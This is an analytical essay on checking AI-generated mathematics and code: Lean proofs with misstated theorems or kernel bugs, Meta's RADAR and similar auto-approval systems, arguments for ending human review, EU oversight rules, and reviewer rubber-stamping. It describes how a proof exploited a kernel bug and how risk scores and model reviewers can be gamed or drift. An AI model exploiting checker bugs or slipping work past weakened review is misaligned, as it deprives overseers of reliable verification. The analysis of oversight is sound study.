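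A reader who trusts Lean's kernel can skip the proof, however long it is, but has to read the statement and any definitions it uses. She also needs to know that the proof adds no assumptions of its own and contains no `sorry`, a placeholder that lets Lean accept an unfinished step. A program can list any added assumptions and uses of `sorry`.

Checking a proof by machine can save people years of reading. In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which has major consequences for the study of prime numbers. The proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean, according to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Reading it at 400 lines an hour would take about 21 years of full-time work. Stating the original Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines with Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

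### Proving the wrong thing

A small mistake can change what a statement means. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a version that uses natural numbers, which include 0 in Lean. That version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Someone trying to prove it would probably notice the mistake.

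A slip that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the proof then succeeds. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately planted one in Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. In effect, he replaced p + q = n with p + q − n = 0. These mean the same in ordinary arithmetic, but subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 + 3 − 20 is 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy the condition for every even number from 6 upwards, and six kernels accepted the proof. The paper is an independent researcher's preprint and can't show how often such slips happen, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

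Some statements are also long once you include their definitions. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of an area of algebra. A Xena post reports that the definitions needed to state the theorem take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. Reading them at 400 lines an hour would take 14 hours, and in practice much longer because mathematical definitions are dense. As of November, the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully.

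He thinks the existence of the proof is the best evidence that the definitions are right. That makes sense, because most accidental mistakes would make a statement like this false and so impossible to prove. The proof is weaker evidence against mistakes that make the statement easier to prove, as in the Goldbach example.

Sometimes the formal statement isn't meant to be the paper's main result. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of these, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture itself, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code might well assume it did.

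The written proof can also differ from the formal one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is still true, but a mathematician who studies the written version may be learning from an argument that nobody has checked. They also prove that translating mathematical text faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result is about all possible texts, but experts can still compare a particular statement with its Lean version.

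### When the checker has a bug

The kernel is itself a program, so it can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open question about a simple rule for generating numbers. Lean accepted the proof, but it was wrong. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that it exploited a missing check in the kernel. Lean's developers had a fix one hour after receiving a short demonstration of the bug.

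The false proof had also passed nanoda, a separate checker meant to guard against such bugs. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a researcher who works on a different kind of proof software objects that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error the main kernel had missed. De Moura, who created Lean, points out that the false proof needed two unrelated bugs, one in each program, and worked only on a week-old version of nanoda. The incident partly supports both of them, because the second checker failed when people needed it, but an up-to-date copy would probably have rejected the proof.

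Lean now comes with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, has its own proof of correctness, and mathematicians used it on the Riemann proof in November. Breitner, who supervised con-leche's development, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a kernel bug unless someone told it to. A wrong or misleading statement therefore seems a more likely problem than a broken kernel, at least for proofs that several current kernels have accepted.

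### Two proofs that people also examined

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is a good example of a formal proof and human readers supporting each other. It concerns polynomials that turn a string of bits into a number between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the change in that number when the bit flips, squared and averaged over all strings. The conjecture is that, however many bits there are, some bit has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, where d is the polynomial's degree and v is the variance of its value. It implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer needs.

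The kernel can't check whether the Lean definition of influence is the right one. If the definition added up the squared changes instead of averaging them, every influence would be 2ⁿ times as large for a string of n bits. The theorem would then follow from a standard inequality, and the kernel would still accept the proof.

*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (PSI, 2026) describes how a system at the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) found the proof on the third day of a run. Lean accepted the proof, and four researchers who had proved a special case in August then read it and wrote a shorter explanation for experts. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) gives the Lean check and the researchers' reading as his two reasons for believing the proof, which he had not yet understood himself. In 2019 he had blogged about an attempted proof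 that turned out to be wrong. A Lean check makes such an error much less likely, but expert readers are better placed to notice if the theorem isn't the one people wanted.

Experts had more to correct in OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists as a well-defined mathematical theory. Physicists use the theory to describe the strong nuclear force. OpenAI announced the proof in October, and a committee of five outside experts examined it. In early November, the committee said it was checking whether the definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal version agreed with the informal one.

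By late November, the committee had accepted the result. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write that the difficult question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the proof, which no proof-checking kernel could have detected. Checking the statement took five specialists about a month, so formal proof can save a great deal of reading but still leave experts with a lot of work.

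### Certainty without understanding

Mathematicians usually want to understand why a theorem is true as well as know that it is true. Aaronson (2026) noted in *The Mathocalypse* that when OpenAI released its papers in October, some had Lean certificates but apparently almost nobody had understood any of the proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent years on one of the problems. She found the AI's written proof confusing and full of unexplained references to earlier work.

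A month earlier, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had warned about this in a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they call solving problems a "tool and proxy" for understanding, which traditionally came from years of talks, discussion and simplification after a proof appeared. They warn that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could stifle new ideas. They also argue that an AI system's ideas will never be fully realised unless mathematicians are willing to develop them and fit them into the rest of the field.

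In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies that ideas of mathematical understanding have always changed. The human proof of the classification of finite simple groups already ran to thousands of pages, more than any one person could fully absorb. Nguyen expects mathematicians to interpret AI proofs together, as they have done with difficult human ones.

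The Aaronson–Ambainis proof shows that this can happen within weeks when a few experts are already working on the problem. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if hundreds of proofs arrived at once, and Aaronson wonders whether people will ever have time to digest them all. Mathematics could build up something like comprehension debt, though with milder consequences, because a correct theorem stays true and doesn't need repair the way a program does when customers' needs change. People who want to extend a result need to understand its proof, but those who only want to use it may not.

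### How far this works for ordinary software

Researchers had verified a few important programs long before 2026, including the seL4 operating-system kernel and the CompCert compiler. AI can now do much of this work. Claude, for example, both wrote the proof checker con-leche and proved it correct, under Breitner's close supervision. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds and executes fewer instructions than Lean's official kernel.

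The proof assumes that a standard form of set theory is consistent, and it relies on the official Lean kernel, which checked it. The proof does not rule out errors caused by a bug in the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program. To reduce that risk, Breitner had AI translate con-leche into Rust and then proved that the translation follows the same checking method. The two languages' compilers are unlikely to have the same bug.

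Con-leche was a good candidate because logicians had already worked out what a proof checker should do. Most programs have no such specification. A specification for the invoice-sorting routine must require that the output be in date order and contain exactly the invoices that went in. Those requirements still don't settle whether "date" means the day the company sent the invoice or the day payment is due, or how long a customer will wait for the list.

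An existing program can sometimes serve as the specification, as con-leche did for its Rust version. In principle, the same approach could have caught Bun's crash on an odd number of bytes. But someone would first have needed precise mathematical models of Zig, Rust and everything Bun connects to. A proof that the two versions always behave identically would also have required the new version to keep the old bugs, which the translation was meant to remove.

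Business and research questions are even harder to specify. For the payment letters, a proof could show that the agent correctly averaged the 1,650 payments left in its file. It would not show that 350 unpaid invoices were missing unless someone had thought to require them in the specification.

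## Which changes can go in without being read by a person?

If reviewers can't read everything, a company has to decide which changes they can skip. A spelling correction on a help page needs less attention than a new tax calculation. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) argues that the amount of checking should depend on the risk. Several companies already let software approve the changes that look safest.

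*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, RADAR, short for Risk Aware Diff Auto Review (a diff is Meta's name for a pull request). Meta built it because code was arriving faster than people could review it. In one year, lines per human-merged change rose by 105.9%, and changes per developer rose by 51%. Adams and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the rise in changes to agents. If both figures apply to the same changes, each developer now produces about three times as many lines (2.059 × 1.51 = 3.11). The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands waiting for review.

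### How a change gets through RADAR

Suppose the invoicing company used RADAR, and an agent proposed deleting a routine that the program no longer needs.

The first step is to identify who or what wrote the change. Some automated changes come from a fixed script, such as one that renames a function everywhere. People approve the script once, and its changes skip both the risk score and the model review. Others come from RACER, Meta's coding agent, which works from runbooks. A runbook is a standing set of instructions for one kind of task, such as removing unused code.

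Meta next checks whether that source is eligible. Over the previous 60 days, a runbook must have caused no production incidents, produced a minimum number of merged changes, and had few changes that people rejected or undid after merging. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or that touch sensitive areas. It also limits how many changes each runbook can produce in a day, with limits ranging from 10 to 2,000. Human authors need a suitable role and a team on call in case the code fails, and interns must have worked at Meta for at least 60 days.

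Static checks then apply fixed rules about the change, such as which files it touches. They exclude open-source code, changes that require additional reviews, and code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on company accounts. For human-written changes, they also exclude drafts, changes that a reviewer has rejected, and anything that matches a list of blocked files and phrases.

A change that passes these checks gets a risk score, and if the score is low enough, a language model reads the code. The model looks for safe patterns, such as formatting or the removal of unused code, and for warning signs, such as logic errors or security holes. It approves the change only if it finds no warning signs and rates its own confidence at least 8 out of 10. An 8 does not mean the model is right 80% of the time. The model may also share blind spots with the agent that wrote the code. A final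 set of deterministic checks, which always give the same result on the same code, runs before the change goes in.

Deleting the unused routine would probably pass. If the agent had also changed how the program rounds tax, the model should classify this as business logic and send the change to a person.

Automated changes that pass the checks merge after a delay, during which a person can reject them. A human author whose change passes can merge it immediately and have a colleague read it later. If that change also passes a stricter set of checks, nobody has to read it.

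### What the risk score measures

*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) explains where the score came from. Meta used to freeze most changes at busy times such as Black Friday, and wanted to let the safe ones through. Its first statistical model used about a dozen facts, including how many files a change touched, how experienced the author was, and whether the same file had been involved in an earlier incident. It couldn't read the code, so it might flag a change that only added a comment to a risky file.

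The researchers then trained a language model on past changes, each labelled by whether it had caused a serious incident. The model scores a new change from its title, test plan and code, and the score is the probability it gives to the "incident" label. In data from 2023, the 10% of changes with the highest scores included 42.3% of those that caused incidents, compared with 27.9% for the older model. The top half included 88.5%. As an example, Adams and colleagues now say that flagging 10% of changes by score can catch 60% of those that cause incidents.

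RADAR's thresholds are percentiles. A threshold at the 20th percentile admits only the 20% of changes with the lowest scores.

| Source of the change | Changes that qualify by risk score |
|---|---|
| Fixed script that people have approved | All of them |
| RACER runbook with a strong safety record | Safest 50% |
| Other runbooks and AI sources | Safest 20% |
| Human author | Safest 5% |

Each part of Meta can override these defaults. One part effectively ignores the score for automated changes and relies on the model review.

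Even a good score misses some dangerous changes. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes a similar model at Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, where about 5% of changes have caused incidents. The model flagged 78.8% of the risky changes in past data. At those rates, about 50 of every 1,000 changes would be risky, and the model would flag about 39 of them and clear the other 11.

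A score like this also needs a long record of failures. Abreu and colleagues trained theirs on 855,282 changes, of which 1,981 had caused serious incidents. A research group that wanted to predict which AI-written papers need an expert reader would have far fewer papers with known fatal errors to train on.

### Are the unread changes really safer?

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed were reverted at one third the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at one fiftieth the rate. Adams and colleagues conclude that RADAR can reduce the review bottleneck without compromising safety.

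But RADAR picks low-risk changes, so they should cause fewer incidents whoever reviews them. Suppose 100 of 100,000 changes cause incidents, and a score flags 10% of all changes, including 60% of those that cause incidents.

| | Changes | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 60 | 0.60% |
| Not flagged | 90,000 | 40 | 0.044% |

The flagged changes are 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident, even if people review both groups in the same way. If people stopped reading the unflagged changes and the number of incidents among them doubled to 80, their incident rate would still be less than a sixth of the flagged changes' rate. A manager who compared only the two rates would think that skipping review was working well.

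The gap at Meta is larger than 13.5, but RADAR also selects changes by their source, by fixed rules and by what the reviewing model finds in the code, all of which favour harmless changes. The figures also cover every change RADAR reviewed, including the 38% it did not merge. Some of those presumably went to human reviewers, so the one-fiftieth figure does not describe unread changes alone.

A fair test would compare automated and human review of changes with the same risk score, ideally by sending a random half to people. Adams and colleagues did not do this, and they acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random and that unmeasured differences may affect the results. They report in a footnote that experts examined every incident and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This is useful evidence for the comparison, but it depends on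 the judgement of people at the company that built the system.

Even with a fair test, the effect on incidents would be hard to measure. In Abreu and colleagues' 2023 data, 0.17% of changes caused a serious incident. If that rate still holds for changes outside RADAR, a rate one fiftieth as high would mean about 18 incidents in 535,290 changes. If people read a random half of those changes and prevented half of the incidents there, that half would have four or five incidents and the unread half about nine. Chance could easily produce that difference. Reverts are more common, so a test could measure the effect on them sooner.

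*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, reports a randomised trial at Meta on the 5% of changes that a model scored as riskiest. Over five weeks, a random half of these 15,794 changes got an additional reviewer and a warning before merging. They received 6.18% more comments than the other half, their authors abandoned 13.09% more of them, and 9.56% more had a final version that scored below the high-risk threshold. But reviewers spent only 0.97% more time looking at the code, and the researchers did not measure incidents. Authors could also avoid the warning by lowering the score, so some may have learned to do that without making the change safer.

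The evidence on loosening the thresholds is weaker. Meta moved one threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile, after which RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues conclude that this did not degrade safety, but they do not report a separate incident rate for the changes between those percentiles, the ones the looser threshold let in.

They also report that RADAR cut the median time from submitting a change to closing it by "over 330%". A time can't fall by more than 100%, so they may mean that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, which would make RADAR's time about 77% shorter. The time changes spent waiting for and undergoing review fell by a more plausible 35%.

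### Similar systems elsewhere

The closest thing to a comparison of reviewed and unreviewed changes at equal risk comes from Vercel, a web-hosting company. Its *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a model that labels each pull request high or low risk. Low-risk pull requests can be merged without review, though engineers may still ask for one. Vercel reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and two of the 513 that people reviewed.

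This suggests that reviewers had very little to catch in low-risk changes, but it doesn't show that skipping review is harmless. Engineers may have asked for reviews of the changes they were less sure about. And with no reverts in 671 changes, the true revert rate could be as high as 0.6%, compared with 0.39% for the reviewed changes. The labels are also imperfect. The model rated 92% of security changes high risk, so the other 8% could go in unread unless they touch files that Vercel always requires a person to review.

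The time saved seems to have improved other reviews. Each reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over 5, and the share of high-risk changes in which reviews raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. But reviewers rubber-stamped about the same share of high-risk changes as before (11.9%, compared with 12.4%). The only rollback linked to an incident during the experiment involved a change that the model had labelled high risk and a person had approved.

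Duolingo, the language-learning company, uses a bot that assesses the risk of each pull request. *Teaching Engineers, Trusting AI* (Deitke, 2026) reports that merge times fell from 18 hours to 12. According to its abstract on the QCon London website, the system approves only 10% of pull requests by itself. If those pull requests had previously taken the average time to merge and now took none, automatic approval alone would have cut the average only to 16.2 hours.

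Shorter queues could explain the rest. By the simple waiting-line formula, if a team can review 10 changes a day and receives 8, each change takes half a day on average, including the wait. If software immediately approves a tenth of the changes, people receive 7.2 a day, and each of those takes 1/(10 − 7.2), or 0.36 days. The average for all changes, including the automatic approvals, falls by 36%, close to Duolingo's one third. Real merge times include much besides queueing, so the match may be a coincidence, but the example shows how a company can gain a lot by automating a few approvals.

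Deitke says that defects did not increase. That is encouraging, but the overall defect rate is a weak test of a system that approves only the safest tenth of changes. If those changes had caused 2% of all defects and began causing twice as many, the total would rise by only 2%.

Automatic approval is spreading. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that over 19% of the company's pull requests go in without a human reviewer. *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests* (Smith, 2026) describes how GitHub now lets its agent approve changes as well as comment on them. PyTorch, a widely used open-source machine-learning library, has its own version of RADAR, called GreenLight, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). The plan PyTorch (2026) announced in May limited automatic approval to changes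 from maintainers who could already approve changes to the same files, because RADAR depends on trusting the author. That limit makes sense, but it means maintainers must still review code from strangers.

### The case for ending human code review

Some programmers would go much further. *Attempting to reverse engineer code review* (Cate, 2026) describes the "software factory" approach, in which no person writes or reviews the code. Teams rely on automated checks instead, because human review would hold everything else up.

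In *Human PR Review Is Next*, Martin (2026) describes how he works under the rule "I will not read a line of this code", after years of reviewing code by hand. He writes the requirements himself. Automated rules block common faults in AI-written code, such as duplication and meaningless tests. Several models then review each change. One sees only the change, another sees the whole project, and another sees only the specification. Agents fix the problems the reviewers find and submit the code for review again. Finally, Martin uses the finished program as a customer would.

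For a service that reports live football scores, for example, he would check that the scores match the games, that replies arrive quickly and that no passwords leak. The agents write tests for these requirements, and he doesn't read the tests line by line either.

His main argument is that human review never guaranteed correct code. Each review pass finds some faults, and AI has made extra passes easy to run. AI can also repair faults quickly, so a fault that gets through does less harm than it used to. He accepts that some bugs will reach users, and he has not fully worked out how to keep requirements accurate at this speed.

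Cate's audit of an open-source project supports part of this argument. She had AI agents turn 20 months of review comments into 57 checks and apply them to about 500 recently merged pull requests. The agents found about 700 problems, and human and AI reviewers had raised only 29% of them. The missed problems did not seem to matter much. Of the 345 the agents could trace, 20 were followed by a bug fix to the same lines, compared with about 17 expected for other new code in the same changes.

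But human reviewers did best on the problems that required judgement, raising 43% of them, compared with 5% of those that a script could find. This supports automating the mechanical checks more than it supports ending human review. The audit also allowed at most 42 days for a bug fix to appear, and Cate points out that it could not measure problems that take longer to emerge, such as a design that makes later changes harder.

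Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, is more sceptical. He maintains Apache DataFusion, an open-source program for querying data, and knows of no valuable production system that agents have built, reviewed and maintained without substantial human review. He still sees a lot of AI-written code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem or treats a symptom. Martin's method might catch code that solves the wrong problem, if the mistake shows up when he uses the program. It would be less likely to catch a patch that treats a symptom, because the program would appear to work.

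### Rare disasters, drifting scores and lost knowledge

Whether people should read low-risk changes depends on how bad the worst mistake could be. Suppose a review costs $50 of a developer's time, one low-risk change in 100,000 would cause a serious failure, and reviewers would catch half of those changes. A company would have to review 200,000 changes, at a cost of $10 million, to prevent one failure on average. That is worth paying if the failure would expose millions of customers' bank details, but not if it would take the help pages offline for an hour.

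A trial with a few hundred changes can't detect a risk that small, yet 331,720 merged changes would be expected to contain about three such disasters. Meta's score predicts how likely an incident is, not how much damage it would do. Excluding financial code and sensitive files helps only where someone has recognised the danger in advance. Martin's approach is therefore much easier to defend for a sports-score service than for a bank. His point about quick repairs is also stronger for the sports service, since an agent can fix a display fault in minutes but can't make leaked data private again.

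Risk scores can also become less accurate over time. Abreu and colleagues warned that their model, which learned from historical data, might need regular retraining. New agents may make mistakes that rarely appear in that data. A percentile threshold can hide the problem, because the safest 50% of changes would still qualify even if every change became twice as risky.

Ending human review could make the score less accurate. People had normally reviewed the changes in Meta's training data, so the model learned which changes cause incidents even after review. If reviewers usually catch a certain kind of mistake, changes that contain it will rarely have caused incidents, and the model may rate them safe. Once nobody reads those changes, the mistakes will get through. Retraining can correct this, but unless the company also audits a random sample of unread changes, it will learn about the problem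 only after incidents occur.

The 60-day record has similar limits. A runbook with 1,000 merged changes and no incidents could still have a true incident rate of about 0.3%, higher than the 0.17% average in the 2023 data. A record built with one model is also weak evidence about the model that replaces it.

A team that stops reading changes will probably build up comprehension debt. Martin concedes that the lost knowledge is a real drawback and that teams will have to find another way to share it. Adams and colleagues write that the trade-off is favourable for now, because the changes RADAR reviews differ from those people usually review, but that this may change as automation expands. They cite a network analysis in support but don't report its figures. Their claim is plausible for deletions of unused code, which teach a reader very little. At Vercel, engineers still chose to review 43%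 of low-risk changes, and some teams did so to share knowledge. Since 70% of those reviews contained no comments, it is unclear how much the engineers learned, though a person can learn from code without commenting on it.

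## What keeps a human approval from becoming a formality?

A reviewer's approval makes a change safer only if she could have spotted a serious fault in it and would then have refused it. She needs enough time, the right knowledge, evidence about what the change does, the authority to say no, and some independence from whoever made it. If any of these is missing, the company can still record her approval, and the record will look the same as one from a careful review.

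Suppose a reviewer has twenty minutes to check an agent's thousand-line change to the invoicing program. At 400 lines an hour, she can read about 130 of them. With a free afternoon she could read them all, but she could still overlook a missing address if she has never heard of the tax rule that requires one. If she sees only the agent's description, she is judging that rather than the code. If her manager has already promised the change to a customer, she may approve it despite finding a fault. If she wrote the original request, she probably won't notice what it left out.

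### What European law requires

European law covers part of this list. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (European Commission, *Article 26*).

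| Condition | What the invoicing reviewer needs | What the two articles require |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Two and a half hours for a thousand lines | Nothing explicit, though "support" might include it |
| Knowledge | The tax rules and how the program works | Competence, training and an understanding of the system's limits |
| Evidence | The request, the code and the test results | The means to monitor the system and interpret its output |
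| Authority | Freedom to reject a change that others are waiting for | The power to ignore, override or stop the system |
| Independence | No part in requesting or producing the change | Separate checks by two people, but only for remote biometric identification |

Article 14 also mentions automation bias, but only requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it. A reviewer can know that people trust machines too much and still trust them too much herself. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch.

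These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to AI used in areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is part of certain regulated products. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* attributes the delay to late technical standards and a need for more guidance. Systems already in use before the rules take effect are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

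Using an agent to edit an invoicing program is not on the list of high-risk uses. If the agent instead wrote software to rank job applicants, Article 14 would cover that software, so someone would have to be able to overrule its rankings. Article 14 still wouldn't set a standard for reviewing the agent's code.

Ben Green doubts that rules like these protect people at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies and concluded that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms. The evidence suggests that they can't do it reliably. Green argues that an oversight rule can then do harm by giving a faulty system false legitimacy. A government agency can cite the human overseer to justify adopting the system, and both the agency and the vendor can avoid responsibility when it goes wrong.

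One proposal would require agencies to first justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence before the agency could use the algorithm.

People can check some AI output well, as the radiologists in the Swedish breast-screening trial did, so Green's pessimism doesn't fit every case. But his remedy makes sense even if oversight usually works. Before the invoicing company tells customers that a person approves every change, it could find out how many faults its reviewers catch.

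### What reviewers say helps

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how reviewers are coping. It draws on interviews with 24 developers at a large software company, most of them chosen for their heavy review load, and on 2,590 survey responses from July and August. In the survey, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding arrived, 22% said it had become easier, and 35% said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to.

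AI review tools did not seem to solve this. Most respondents thought AI had made their own reviews better (78%) and faster (68%), yet those who used it for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. The link is weak (r = 0.16), and the most likely explanation is that overloaded people turn to AI. One developer built a review agent after realising that he could spend eight hours a day on reviews. A survey can't show whether he would be even further behind without it. But if AI review had removed most of the burden, its users should have had an easier time than non-users.

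Respondents also said which other strategies they had used or seen, and picked the two most helpful. The table shows some of the answers.

| Strategy | Used or seen | In top two |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Reviewers get more context on the author's intent | 36% | 26% |
| The team writes down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
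| Management encourages or rewards review | 27% | 16% |
| The team blocks changes over a certain size | 18% | 11% |
| The company assigns more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |
| The company offers training or knowledge-sharing sessions | 12% | 10% |

Newman and colleagues conclude that three approaches help most: companies should support and resource review, authors and tools should take back some of the work, and reviewers should concentrate on what matters most. The middle one has the best support in these figures. Support for resourcing depends on what the company pays for. Only about a third of the people who had seen extra staff or hours put them in their top two, compared with about four in five for training. (Someone who had seen only one or two strategies had little choice, which flatters the rarer ones.)

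The evidence for directing attention is weaker. In a separate question about eight ways to manage attention, being selective within a change and setting aside more time tied for first. Each had an estimated 16% chance of being a respondent's favourite, compared with 12.5% if respondents chose at random.

All these answers are opinions, from the 9% of invited developers who responded. Nobody checked whether the popular strategies helped reviewers catch more faults. The developers also had no good remedy for relying too much on AI, although 46% worried at least half the time that this overreliance had made their own review insufficient.

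### Making a change easier to judge

Dividing a thousand-line change into five 200-line pieces would let the reviewer read each in half an hour, well within the limits suggested by the Cisco study. But if she needs ten minutes to recall the context each time, splitting the change adds 40 minutes to the review. The author also has to run the tests and answer comments five times. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees could produce five pull requests a day but said that this follow-up work held them back. Another interviewee's team had several changes open at once that depended on one another, and could not know what merging them would do. A size limit therefore works best if each piece makes sense alone.

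Authors who read their own submissions spare the reviewer obvious mistakes and can answer her questions. This seems to be getting rarer. Among the developers surveyed, 49% said authors were now more often unable to explain a change, and 26% said less often. One manager asks his team to run a review agent before submitting, then runs the same check himself to see whether they did. His check shows whether the agent ran, but not whether the author understood the code. A reviewer could instead ask about one decision, such as why the address lookup tries three times, and send the change back if the author doesn't know. Neither method replaces an independent reader, who may think of a requirement that the author forgot.

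The high rejection rate for plans in Claude Code suggests that people do engage with them. The manager who checks up on his team also asks for a plan document with each change, covering the design and the reasons for it. No study seems to have measured whether approving plans prevents faults. Some teams are starting to review the design and the code together instead, because an agent can produce a working prototype so quickly. Less is lost than before if they reject the prototype, since it may represent only an hour of an agent's work, but the reviewer still has to work out the design from the code.

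Salesforce, which sells business software, tried to make large changes easier to follow by grouping them by purpose. Appajodu and Boyapati report in *Scaling Code Reviews* that the company's code volume rose by about 30% and that pull requests regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines. Reviewers spent no more time on the largest changes than before, or even less, and the company took this as a sign that reviewers were no longer really engaging with those changes.

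Suppose an agent's change fixes the missing-address crash and also alters how the program rounds tax. An ordinary review tool shows the files one after another, with the two changes mixed together. Salesforce's tool, Prizm, first divides the code without splitting functions or modules. It then proposes broad groups and merges related ones, based on which parts depend on each other, which files they share and how similar they are in meaning. Ideally, the reviewer would see one group for the address and another for tax, and ask why the tax code had changed. The full analysis takes up to five minutes for a large change, but it runs in the background.

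The idea is sensible, but Appajodu and Boyapati give no figures on whether reviewers using Prizm find more faults. Prizm could also make review worse, because a reviewer might be less likely to notice the tax change if the model put it in the address group than if it appeared in a plain list of files. Newman and colleagues warn that tools that direct reviewers' attention can make reviewers worse at finding defects on their own.

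### Limiting the load and rotating reviewers

Some open-source projects limit the pull requests they take on for review. Ronacher gives the example of Pi, which automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers have no reason to trust and sometimes takes "OSS vacations" (breaks from open-source work). He contrasts it with OpenClaw, which had more than 2,500 open pull requests in February 2026. At ten a day, reviewers would need more than 250 working days to clear them, even if no more arrived. By then, many would be too out of date to merge.

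Closing submissions unread protects the maintainers' time, but the project loses good fixes from strangers, and newcomers have no easy way to earn trust. Reviewers also can't rely on a colleague's track record as much as before. One person Newman and colleagues interviewed used to review reliable colleagues' code less strictly, but now reviews every change as strictly as an intern's, because nobody can tell how much of it the colleague wrote. A company can't refuse changes from its own staff as easily, but it could limit how many unreviewed changes each developer has open. Developers would then have a reason to finish or withdraw old changes before asking an agent for more.

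Yu and colleagues found that reviewers approved more of agents' changes as they gained experience. They suggest three remedies for habituation but have tested none of them. One is to rotate reviewers so that no one person handles too many pull requests from agents. But a new reviewer often knows less about the code. In Chen and Stratton's data, reviewers usually knew the code already, so frequent rotation might bring closer attention but lose that knowledge.

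Another is a streak audit, in which a second person checks the work of anyone who has approved many changes in a row. Its usefulness depends on how often reviewers normally reject changes. The reviewers in that study approved 42.4% of changes in their latest reviews. At that rate, the chance of approving ten in a row is about 1 in 5,000 if the decisions are independent, so a streak of ten is worth checking. For permission prompts, which users approve 97% of the time, even 50 approvals in a row would happen by chance more than a fifth of the time.

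The third is a dashboard that shows reviewers how their approval rate has changed, alongside the defects that later appeared in the code. The defect figures are essential, because an approval rate can also rise when the code gets better.

### Checking a random sample again

A company can also measure what its approvals are worth. One way is to take a random sample of approved changes and have someone examine them again with plenty of time. Suppose a senior engineer rechecks 300 changes and finds no serious fault. If a share p of all approved changes is faulty, the chance that n randomly chosen changes are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest fault rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set this chance to 5%:

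(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With 300 clean changes, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its approved changes are faulty. If the engineer had found two faults, the limit would be about 2.1%.

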